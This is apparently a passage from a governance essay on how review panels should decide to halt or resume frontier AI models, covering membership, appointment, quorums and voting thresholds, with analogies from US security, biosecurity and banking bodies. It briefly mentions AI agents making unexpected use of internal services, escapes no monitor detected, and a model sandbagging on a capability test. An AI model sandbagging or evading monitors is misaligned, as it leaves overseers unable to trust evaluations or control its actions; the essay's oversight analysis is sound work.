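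These findings come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Five of the six rows rely largely on what companies chose to publish about themselves. The table omits events that nobody noticed and events that a company noticed but kept quiet. There is good reason to think that some events went unnoticed, because OpenAI's investigators traced agents' first unexpected use of the internal software service back to 20 April, three months before the alert that made the company stop. An average response time calculated from the table would make companies look faster than they are, because it would leave out escapes that no monitor detected.

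## Who should sit on a review body, and who should appoint them?

In most of the 2026 cases, whoever stopped a model also decided when to start it again. A company or legislature that wanted a different arrangement could give the final decision to the company's executives, its board, a trust with power over the board, a government agency, a government-licensed private body, or a joint panel with members from several of these.

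An invented case makes the five easier to compare. On a Monday, a company learns that its new model may be able to find serious flaws in widely used software without human help. In a test, the model reported three previously unknown flaws. One tester believes it found them unaided, while another suspects the test's instructions contained a hint. The company has told customers it will release the model on Thursday.

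### Five places to put the decision

Executives have the most control over what happens next. They can question both testers on Monday afternoon, stop the launch, and have engineers repeat the test without the possible hint. Giving them the final decision makes sense if staff report bad news to them without softening it and if a mistake would hurt them enough to make them careful. The main objection is their conflict of interest. If the repeated test is still unclear on Wednesday night, the people who promised the launch date have to decide whether the doubt justifies missing it.

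A board or trust is the most practical check available now, because a company's board can overrule the chief executive without any new law, and a trust like Anthropic's adds people with no financial interest in the company. But directors have to hear about the problem in time, understand it and be willing to act. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Such directors could sensibly discuss how much risk to accept, but few could tell whether a hint had invalidated a capability test.

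The best argument for a government agency is that most of the people at risk neither own the company nor work for it, and only a government answers to them at elections. An agency can also bind every company at once, and it may know things that nobody else does, such as whether a hostile state is already using one of the three flaws. All this assumes that the agency has skilled staff free that week and that politicians leave them alone. The vacancy at the top of the US testing center in 2026 and the concerns about its independence suggest that neither assumption is safe.

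A licensed private body could combine technical skill with some distance from the company's sales. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information should check companies' safety claims. They don't propose that auditors decide on releases, so a licensed body with that power would go further than their plan. But companies might choose and pay their own reviewers, a problem shared by the certifiers that California considered. The paper's remedies include standard contract terms, which would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and an overseer that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of its contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably gain work from the plan.

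Company engineers, outside evaluators, officials and people exposed to the risk each lack something that another group has. A joint panel would bring them into one discussion, where an engineer who claims that a safeguard works would face somebody with a reason to doubt it. This works only if members see the same evidence and feel free to disagree. Critics usually object that panels are slow and spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. Members can also negotiate a compromise that none of them would defend alone.

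| Who decides | What they could do on Monday | What they could do by Thursday | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Stop the launch and order a new test | Decide with the full evidence, and the sales forecast, in front of them | Release the model because the new test proved nothing |
| Board or trust | Hear that there is a problem, if management tells them | Read a summary and ask for a delay | Trust a summary that leaves out the testers' disagreement |
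| Government agency | Receive notice, if a law or agreement requires it | Begin its own test, if staff are free | Let the date pass, or order a broad stop on thin evidence |
| Licensed body | Start a new test, if its evaluators already work inside the company | Report on what the model can do | Go easy on a client, or delay too long because delay costs it little |
| Joint panel | Meet by video, if its members already have their appointments and clearances | Weigh options such as giving software maintainers access first | Fail to agree |

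Executives are best suited to Monday's decision, when someone has to stop the launch, but the joint panel seems best suited to Thursday's, which is whether to accept the doubt that remains after testing. A company could let any senior executive impose a hold and require the panel's agreement to lift it. The company's board could still notice if executives never called the panel.

No law is needed to make an outside board's decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues explain that a contract can do this, although a company that ignored a decision would face only a claim for breach of contract. The contract could let the company's directors override a decision if they reached the same majority as the outside board had. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful board, and they are probably right, but a refusal would at least show how much control the company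 wanted to keep.

### A table for opposed interests

The US government already uses a joint panel for a closely related problem. When an agency finds an unknown flaw in software, it can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign governments or criminals. The panel decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests that an agency has at stake.

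The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. The charter creates an Equities Review Board with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the White House budget office. The agency that submits a flaw recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret, and the board's secretariat notifies the other members within one working day. Agencies with an interest then have five working days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists from the agencies involved hold talks within seven working days. If they can't settle the dispute, it goes to the board, which takes a majority vote if it can't reach consensus. An agency that still disagrees can appeal through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

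The appeal is valuable because an agency that loses the vote has an option besides giving in or leaking, and the majority knows it may have to defend its reasoning to the White House. The timetable would be less useful for an AI release. Those steps could take 13 working days before a disputed flaw reached the board, and the imaginary company has three calendar days.

The results are hard to judge. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were reconsiderations of cases from earlier years, so a decision to keep a flaw secret can be reversed. The appendix lists the number of disclosed flaws that makers had since repaired as unknown. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that the government can exclude some flaws from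 review. Congress receives the number of submissions and exclusions only in a classified report, so the public can't tell whether the 39 were most of the total or a small part of it.

The board's agencies have different interests, but they all belong to the same government. The hospitals and software makers that would suffer from an unrepaired flaw have no seat, so they depend on the Commerce or Homeland Security official to speak for them.

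### Which seats does a panel need?

It is safer to decide first what a review panel will have to find out, and then add members only if they can help answer those questions. Companies tend instead to choose eminent people first and then find something for them to discuss.

| Question | Who could answer it | What they might ask about the three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test measure what it seemed to measure? | An evaluation scientist | Does the model still find the flaws without the hint? |
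| What harm could someone do with this ability? | A specialist in the field of harm, here a researcher who looks for software flaws | How many attackers could already find flaws like these? |
| Could someone steal the model, or could it escape? | A security engineer | Who can copy the weights, and what can the model reach? |
| Would the safeguards work in daily use? | Someone who runs the service | Can staff vet users and watch their accounts by Thursday? |
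| What does the law require or allow? | A lawyer | Does the company have to report the result, and to whom? |
| Who would bear the remaining risk? | Someone from the exposed group, here a manager of hospital networks | How long would hospitals need to install repairs? |

In a cyber case, the second and third seats both need a computer security expert, but one person may not be qualified for both. A researcher who breaks into other people's software may know little about the company's own network. OpenAI's July incident depended on the condition of an internal software service, which an outside expert on attacks would have had no reason to know about.

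A review body should choose its subject specialist to suit the risk. A virologist has little to add on software flaws, and a panel with a permanent seat for every specialty would be too large to meet quickly. Schuett and colleagues note that boards can invite outsiders for particular questions, as Microsoft's ethics committee regularly does with engineers.

The seat for people exposed to the risk is the easiest to fill badly. A single "public member" can't speak for everybody, and a technical panel may ignore one who has no particular knowledge. A hospital network manager knows how quickly hospitals repair their systems, which directly affects the decision. The manager's job would be to help judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though, as some engineers will object, they can't judge the model itself.

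The AI ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues list had between 7 and 22 members, and most boards have 10 to 20. Larger boards can handle more cases and cover more fields, but their members find it harder to talk and agree. These boards weren't designed for emergencies. One of the largest, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, normally gives at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting. For a three-day decision, the six seats in the table plus a second specialist in the field of harm would make a panel of seven. A company could draw them from a standing pool of about twenty people, so that someone could still answer each question if a member was on holiday or had a conflict of interest.

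### How Google lost a council in nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the chief executive of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year, beginning in April. On 4 April, Google added a note to the announcement saying it was ending the council.

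Most of the anger concerned Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees published an open letter demanding her removal over what they described as her hostility to transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Segal (2019) reported that 2,476 employees signed it. According to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019), the drone executive's seat also revived worries about military uses of AI. The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up.

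Schuett and colleagues treat this as a failure of appointment and recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose the first members. Google made its choices hard to defend, even though it may have wanted a range of views and any council with a real range might have upset somebody. Its announcement listed each member's credentials without explaining which question that person would help to answer. If Google had publicly created a seat for, say, conservative opinion on technology policy, employees could have argued about whether the seat should exist before anyone occupied it. Instead, the argument was about one woman's character and opinions, and Google had no published standard to point to.

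Even a panel of acceptable people needs a written right to be consulted, because otherwise the company can keep its members and still ignore them. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an eleven-member ethics board that lasted three years. Nine members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

Schuett and colleagues would let a board choose its own later members, because a company that keeps filling the seats can gradually change the board's direction. But members may then choose people like themselves. Splitting the appointments would guard against both risks. On a panel of seven, the company could appoint the security engineer and the person who runs the service, a professional society could appoint the evaluation scientist and the two specialists in the field of harm, and a government could appoint the lawyer and the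 member who represents people exposed to the harm. No single party would then choose a majority. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, appoints every member of its Safety Advisory Group.

### The bird flu papers

Even a well-qualified panel can depend on whoever chooses what information it receives. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had changed the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people.

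The board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members were unanimous, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over the journals. The government passed on the board's advice as non-binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reports that Fouchier's group disagreed but sent a revised paper. The board's chair, Paul Keim, expected the details to get out eventually and wanted to buy time for work on vaccines and drugs.

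In February 2012 Kawaoka and Fouchier presented further unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

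The majority gave several reasons for the change. The revised papers didn't appear to offer anything that would soon help an attacker. New information about how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that knowing the mutations could improve outbreak monitoring. The majority also feared that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States withheld useful health data. In December, officials had said they were working on a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but in March the board found there was still no workable system. This probably made its earlier compromise less attractive, since many people preparing for an outbreak would also have been unable to see the details.

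The majority of 12 and the minority of 6 disagreed about the facts as well as the acceptable risk. The majority thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority concluded from the same paper by Fouchier that his altered viruses did spread that way and seemed as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could use the data quickly. Another experiment or an independent reading of the data might have settled the dispute about lethality, whereas more discussion of values would not have.

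Michael Osterholm, one of the six, then accused the organisers of bias. He wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his complaint that most of the experts at the meeting did this kind of research themselves and so had an interest in the result. CityNews (2012) reported that he also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless".

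Amy Patterson of the NIH denied that her staff had steered the board towards any answer. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that some of Osterholm's claims rested on misunderstandings and that he hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, but its news service covered both letters.

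Her reply is fair to her staff, but the design still has a flaw. The NIH had funded both studies. Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), which the health secretary renewed days after the vote, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and prepares the agenda. Even when everyone acts in good faith, staff who know flu researchers will tend to invite flu researchers, and a member who may comment on an agenda has much less influence than the person who writes it. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that on 20 April the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board's new advice.

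An AI review panel should therefore have its own secretary, who doesn't report to the team behind the model, and members should be able to call witnesses themselves. In Monday's case, this could simply mean making sure both testers speak.

### Keeping members independent

The biosecurity board's charter also protects independence by giving members overlapping terms of up to four years, so a new secretary can't easily replace everyone at once. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewal preserves experience, but it also gives members a reason to please whoever renews them. A single term of three or four years seems safer for a panel that may have to stop a profitable release, and overlapping the terms would preserve some of the experience.

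Removing members should be difficult, because long terms mean little if members can easily be removed. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would never allow a member to be removed for a decision on a case.

Pay can also compromise members, as can the lack of it. People who have to drop everything for three days need proper pay, or the panel will consist of retired people and those whose employers can spare them. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended and travel. Members of Meta's board work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure sums. The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Meta pays several years' funding into a trust in advance, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the budget.

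Conflicts of interest will be common, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction. A strict waiting period for panel members might leave too few evaluation scientists to fill the seats. It might be better to let people who recently worked for the company or a close rival, or who own shares in either, give evidence but not vote. The biosecurity board's consultants have no vote either, and its charter leaves recused members out when counting a quorum, so that one conflict doesn't block a decision. Limiting who votes would not have addressed Osterholm's complaint in the bird flu case, which was about speakers, so witnesses should declare their interests too.

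Every member of the biosecurity board holds a security clearance of Secret or higher, so the whole board could attend the classified briefing in March 2012. Members of an AI panel will need the same clearance if the panel has to know whether a foreign state already has a particular capability. Background checks take far longer than three days, so members have to obtain clearance before there is anything to review. The drawback is that this gives the government a say in who can serve, because a member without clearance may have to leave the room when the most important evidence is presented.

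Even cleared and independent members can end up judging from a summary instead of the full evidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may delay information, present it misleadingly or bury the important part in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to governance records and staff interviews as well as the model itself, and let a few people read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. A panel deciding on the three software flaws would need the complete records of the model's runs, the test instructions with the suspected hint, and time alone with each tester. A two-page summary would probably describe the results as "mixed", which would be accurate but too vague to help the panel much.

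## How many members must take part, and how many votes should stop a model?

Suppose the company in the invented case has set up its panel of seven. On Thursday morning only three members join the video call, and two of them vote to release the model. The quorum and the voting rule determine whether their decision is valid, and the company should have chosen both before anyone knew what the vote would be about.

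A quorum prevents a small faction from deciding for everyone. Without one, somebody who wanted a release could schedule the meeting for a time when the sceptics could not attend. A quorum offers less protection if a decision needs only a majority of those present. On a seven-member panel with a quorum of four, three votes could then release a model that the other four members would have stopped. Schuett and colleagues note that a board can instead require a majority of its full membership, which here would mean four votes however many people attend.

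A quorum also lets members block a decision by staying away. If a seven-member panel needs five members present, any three can do this, even if they would have lost the vote by four to three. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum or majority could bias a board towards inaction. If a review body fails to act, the default outcome determines whether the model stays on hold or is released.

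### How often could the panel meet?

Suppose that each of the seven members is reachable within two hours with probability 0.7, and that one member's availability has nothing to do with another's. If a is the probability of reaching one member, the probability of reaching at least q out of n is

Σ (from k = q to n) C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. If each seat also has an alternate who is equally easy to reach, the probability that someone can fill the seat rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

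| Quorum, out of seven | Met within two hours, no alternates | Met with one alternate per seat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 65% | 98% |
| 6 | 33% | 87% |
| 7 | 8% | 52% |

A quorum of six with alternates is as easy to reach as a quorum of four without them. A company that wants its review body to meet quickly can therefore appoint more alternates who are qualified for their seats, instead of lowering the quorum.

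A quorum can also require certain kinds of members. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, needs seven members, at least one of whom represents a regional Federal Reserve Bank. Alternates count towards the seven, and any three members can call a meeting, so the chair can't avoid a decision by never scheduling a meeting.

On the AI panel, requiring one particular specialist would cut the chance of a valid meeting with five members from 65% to 52%, because that person is unreachable 30% of the time. Accepting either of two specialists would cut it only to 63%, which is a practical reason for the panel to have a second specialist in the field of harm.

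These figures assume that members' absences are independent, but people take the same holidays and attend the same conferences. Suppose that on three days in four each person is reachable with probability 0.85, and on the fourth day with probability 0.25. The average is still 0.7, but alternates raise the chance of a quorum of five only to 78%, compared with 98% if absences are independent. On the fourth day the chance is 14%, even with alternates. Alternates in another time zone, or on a written holiday rota, would help more than alternates who are away at the same times as the members.

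### How many votes should stop a model?

If exactly five members take part, the panel has its quorum and must vote. Suppose each member judges correctly with probability 0.7, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and errors are independent. Each member then votes to stop a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.3. The formula for the quorum also gives the probability of at least a given number of votes to stop.

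| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Better than requiring one more vote if a missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 241 needless holds |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 44 needless holds |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 16% | 8 needless holds |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 1.5 needless holds |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% | n/a |

The last column assumes that 5% of the models under review are dangerous. To see where the 44 comes from, compare the two-vote rule with a majority. They give different results only when exactly two members vote to stop, which happens with 13.23% of dangerous models and 30.87% of safe ones. If d is the share of reviewed models that are dangerous, the two-vote rule is better when

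cost of a missed danger / cost of a needless hold > ((1 − d) / d) × (0.3087 / 0.1323).

With d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19 × 2.33, or about 44, so the two-vote rule is worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least about 44 times as bad as a needless hold. In 1,000 reviews, the rule would stop about seven more dangerous models and 293 more safe ones. The threshold depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. It would be 231 if only 1% of reviewed models were dangerous, and about nine if 20% were.

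When exactly two of the five members vote to stop, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 2%. A company might still stop the model because a 2% chance of disaster may be worse than a near-certain delay, but it should expect most of the holds that result from a two-vote rule to prove needless.

Whether the two-vote rule is worth its needless holds depends on how much harm a missed danger could do. Suppose each needless hold costs the company and its customers $1 billion, so 44 cost $44 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a missed danger had a one-in-five chance of causing $300 billion in damage, its expected cost would be $60 billion, and the two-vote rule would be better. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected cost would be $30 billion, and requiring a majority would be better. For a model that could at worst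 cause modest fraud, two votes would be far too few to stop it.

### The jury theorem and its limits

The usual mathematical argument for group decisions is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. It assumes that an odd number of people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and that each person has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. At p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five, and 92% in a group of eleven. If p is below one half, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right.

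*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. In the example above, only one model in twenty is dangerous, and one kind of error does much more harm than the other, so the jury theorem doesn't show that a majority is the right rule for stopping a model.

Condorcet's least realistic assumption is that voters make errors independently. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists discussion, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons why votes are correlated. When votes are highly correlated, adding voters helps little. Members of an AI panel will usually see the same test results, read the same staff summary and talk before they vote.

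Suppose that in half of all reviews the five members adopt the conclusion of one summary, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. Each member is as competent as before, but a majority now stops 77% of dangerous models instead of 84%, and the two-vote rule stops 83% instead of 97%. The break-even figure stays at 44, because copying halves both the extra dangerous models the two-vote rule catches and the extra needless holds it causes.

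A more general model comes from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each member's judgement combines a part that everyone shares with a part of their own. If ρ is the correlation between members' underlying judgements, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 25%. One person alone errs 30% of the time, so an unlimited supply of colleagues would remove only about a sixth of the errors.

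Li and Hai also measured such correlations among 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes on whether to accept facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions. Models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6. Repeated answers from one model were so similar that three votes were barely better than one, which matters if a company wants to count copies of an AI monitor as a panel. Choosing the number of votes required according to how harmful each kind of error is reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a majority, and allowing for correlation reduced it by about 3% more. People on a review panel may behave differently from language models, but the result suggests that a company should first decide how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other. A panel that hears ten cases a year would produce too few votes to estimate the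 correlations well.

Their model also implies that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if members' errors are more closely correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For example, if all seven members rely on the same test, an AI model that sandbags on it could falsely reassure them all, so their approvals would be about as reliable as that one test.

Correlation between members doesn't always make a majority vote unreliable. *More, better or different?* (2024) derives a minimum accuracy for a majority from the correlations between pairs of members, but gives a case in which that minimum is zero even though the majority is always right. The reliability of the vote depends on whether members fail on the same cases. A panel could reduce shared failures by asking two members to read the original test records before they see the summary, and by having everyone write down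 a vote before the discussion.

### Five votes at the Federal Reserve

US financial law has rules for groups that must take risky decisions quickly. The board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven seats. At least five governors must vote for emergency lending, and under the current law, reproduced by the Federal Reserve, the Treasury Secretary must approve the programme first. The board must give congressional committees its reasons within seven days of authorising a loan.

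The lending always needs five votes, so an absent governor has the same effect as one who votes no. Congress therefore wrote an exception into the U.S. Code for when some governors can't be reached. Those who are available may approve the lending if there are at least two of them and they are unanimous. They must find in writing that they have tried every means of contacting the others and that waiting would seriously harm the economy. The absent governors and two congressional committees then receive these findings. The borrower must repay on demand.

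The board used the exception on 14 March 2008 to lend to Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. LawFuel reported that two seats were vacant and that four governors voted unanimously. The Federal Reserve later said that the fifth governor was on his way back from Helsinki.

The exception allows members to approve a loan with fewer votes, but the vote must be unanimous, the members must give written reasons, and the lender must be able to call the loan back. An AI company could use a similar rule for rare urgent releases. If only two members could be reached, they could approve access for a few security teams, since the company can later revoke that access, but they shouldn't be able to approve publishing the weights.

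The Federal Reserve's *Rules of Organization* (2017) set a quorum of four for ordinary business, or everyone in office if there are three or fewer, and leave recused members out of the count. In an emergency, a majority of those in office is enough. The chair decides whether there is an emergency, so one person can shrink the quorum. But the chair can't use this power to avoid the five votes required for emergency lending, because Congress set that number. Similarly, eCFR's *Functions delegated to Board members or staff* lets three governors act when there is no quorum, but not on decisions for which a statute requires more than three votes. A company could likewise set the number of votes needed for a release in a rule that its chief executive can't change alone.

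### The bank rescue of March 2023

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest solution for its insurance fund, which can leave larger depositors with losses. The systemic risk exception allows it to choose a different solution when a failure threatens the wider financial system.

The exception requires written recommendations from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, after which the Treasury Secretary decides in consultation with the President (Congressional Research Service, 2026). These bodies can move fast. On Sunday 12 March 2023, they announced that the FDIC would guarantee all deposits at the failed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2024). By April 2024, the FDIC projected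 that covering the uninsured deposits would cost it $16.3 billion.

The case shows that a demanding voting rule can be met quickly, but it is poor evidence that several approvals are independent checks. The FDIC's memorandum on the recommendation noted that the Federal Reserve expected to make a comparable one and that the Treasury Secretary expected to approve. Coordination was sensible during a bank run, when acting in sequence might have taken too long. But it also meant that if all three institutions had relied on the same mistaken forecast, the extra votes would not have caught the error.

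Congress required its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review each use of the exception afterward. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) examined three uses from 2008 and 2009 and raised concerns about moral hazard, meaning that banks may take more risks if they expect a rescue. If outside reviewers similarly examined every AI release allowed by exception, they could notice if exceptions were becoming routine.

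A rule that requires a fraction of members to agree must also define which members count. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, which covers placing a failing financial company in receivership, requires the votes of two-thirds of the members of each board "then serving". Vacant seats therefore don't count against a proposal, but absent members do. A board with seven members in office needs five votes, and a board with three needs two. This lets a depleted board keep working, but it gives whoever fills the seats a reason to leave some empty.

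### When the quorum disappears

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between US employers, workers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members, and two of their terms were about to end. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three, expecting that the two who remained could keep deciding cases as a majority of that group. Those two, a Democrat and a Republican, had decided almost 600 cases by March 2010, according to Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority To Act*.

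In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board had no authority to decide cases on its behalf. The government had argued that letting them do so would keep the board efficient. The two members came from different parties and had to agree on every case, but their decisions were still open to challenge because too few people had taken part. An AI company that relied on an approval from too few reviewers could face the same argument from its insurer, or from victims who sue after an accident.

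The NLRB lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired one of its members, and regained it on 7 January 2026. During the gap, regional offices investigated some complaints and ran union elections, but the board could not issue final decisions (National Law Review, *NLRB Has a Quorum*, 2026). In its first published decision afterwards, the board ruled that regional directors may keep using their delegated powers if it loses its quorum again (Mondaq, *The NLRB In April 2026*, 2026).

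It has become easier for a US president to end an agency's quorum by firing its members. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that, days later, Trump fired two of the commission's members and the third resigned, leaving none. Career staff could continue the commission's daily work, but the gap could affect decisions on voting technology and standards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*). The advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) that the Federal Election Commission, which enforces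 campaign finance law, had lacked a quorum for nearly a year.

A president could empty a future US agency with power over AI models in the same way, which would either freeze the industry or remove the control, depending on what happens by default when the agency can't vote. A company's leadership could do much the same to an internal panel by leaving seats vacant. The founding rules should therefore explicitly name staff who can still impose a hold when the panel has no quorum, since the NLRB's improvised arrangement of 2007 failed in court.

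### Different votes for stopping and resuming

If all five members vote, "two votes stop the model" and "four votes release it" are the same rule. They differ when someone is absent or abstains. Suppose three members favour release, one opposes it and one is absent. Under the first rule the model is released, because only one member voted to stop it, but under the second it is not, because only three voted to release it. Requiring a set number of votes for release makes an absence count against release, which suits a step that is hard to undo.

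The number of votes needed to stop a model must also fit the size of the panel. If two votes out of seven are enough, the panel will stop 67% of safe models. Requiring three out of seven lowers that to 35% and still stops 97% of dangerous models, the same share as two out of five. Release then needs five votes, the same number as emergency lending at the Federal Reserve. Under the split appointments suggested earlier, the company's two appointees and the government's two could not release a model without at least one of the professional society's three.

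Lifting a hold needs its own rule. Otherwise a company could stop a model with three votes and release it with an ordinary majority a week later. The table shows the results of two successive votes by seven members, each of whom is right 70% of the time in the first vote. The calculation treats the second vote as independent of the first, which is a generous assumption.

| First vote | Second vote, on held models | Dangerous models released in the end | Safe models still held |
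|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | None | 13% | 13% |
| Three can stop | Four can lift; members still right 70% of the time | 15% | 4% |
| Three can stop | Five can lift; members still right 70% of the time | 6% | 12% |
| Three can stop | Four can lift; new tests make members right 90% of the time | 3% | 0.1% |

A cautious first vote followed by an easy second one, with no better evidence, releases more dangerous models than a single majority vote because it gives each held model another chance to get through. If new tests make members right 90% of the time, the number of votes needed to lift a hold hardly matters, since nearly all the dangerous models released are ones the first vote missed. Lifting a hold should therefore require five votes until the panel has the results of specified new tests, after which four could be enough.

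### Could a few cautious members block everything?

Under the three-vote rule, two members who voted to stop every model would need only one of the other five to join them, and 83% of safe models would go on hold. Three such members could stop every model on their own. Even reasonable members might vote this way to protect their reputations, because people remember who approved a disaster, while few can identify a needless hold.

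A majority rule would remove the minority's power to stop a model, but also the protection that power gives when missing a danger would do great harm. It seems better to let a minority delay a model without letting it make the final decision. The three members who stop a model should have to name the test result that would change their minds, and a majority should be able to reject a test that nobody could complete. Once the results arrive, four votes are enough to decide. Members who still object can write a dissent for the company's board, but they can't require another test.

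A hold on a model could also have a time limit. One US banking rule, reproduced by BankersOnline, lets the Federal Reserve impose extra reserve requirements in extraordinary circumstances if five governors agree. The requirements lapse after 180 days, and each extension needs five votes again. When a hold on an AI model expires, the review body should have to vote again before the model can be released. Otherwise, a company could get its model released by delaying the tests.

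A single worried member should have less power than three. When the Federal Reserve's board has delegated a decision to staff, one governor's vote can make the full board review it, but that governor can't reverse the decision alone. Similarly, one member of an AI panel could stop a release for three days and call a meeting. After that, the hold would continue only if two more members voted for it.

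## How fast must a decision come, and how can a review body keep up?

A three-day hold by a single member suits a model awaiting launch, but would be far too slow for an agent already breaking into another company's network. An urgent review therefore needs several deadlines, with smaller and easier decisions due first.

The work has five stages. The first, detection, ends when a monitor or a person raises an alarm. Someone then makes an initial assessment of whether the alarm is genuine and whether the model is still acting. Next, an interim hold stops the risky activity while testers collect evidence. In the full review, reviewers determine what the model can do and decide how much risk to accept. Finally, they either renew the hold, with reasons, or end it.

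OpenAI describes similar stages in its 2026 legal framework: detection and triage, then investigation and mitigation, then reports to outside authorities. It expects alarms from users, regulators and journalists as well as from its own monitors. The framework sets no time limits in hours for these stages, although OpenAI's internal incident plan may do so.

### What sets the deadlines

For an incident in progress, the limit is the time until somebody suffers harm that nobody can undo. If that happens H minutes after the start, the company has to satisfy

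D + A + S < H,

where D is the time it takes to detect the problem, A the time to assess it, and S the time to carry out the stop.

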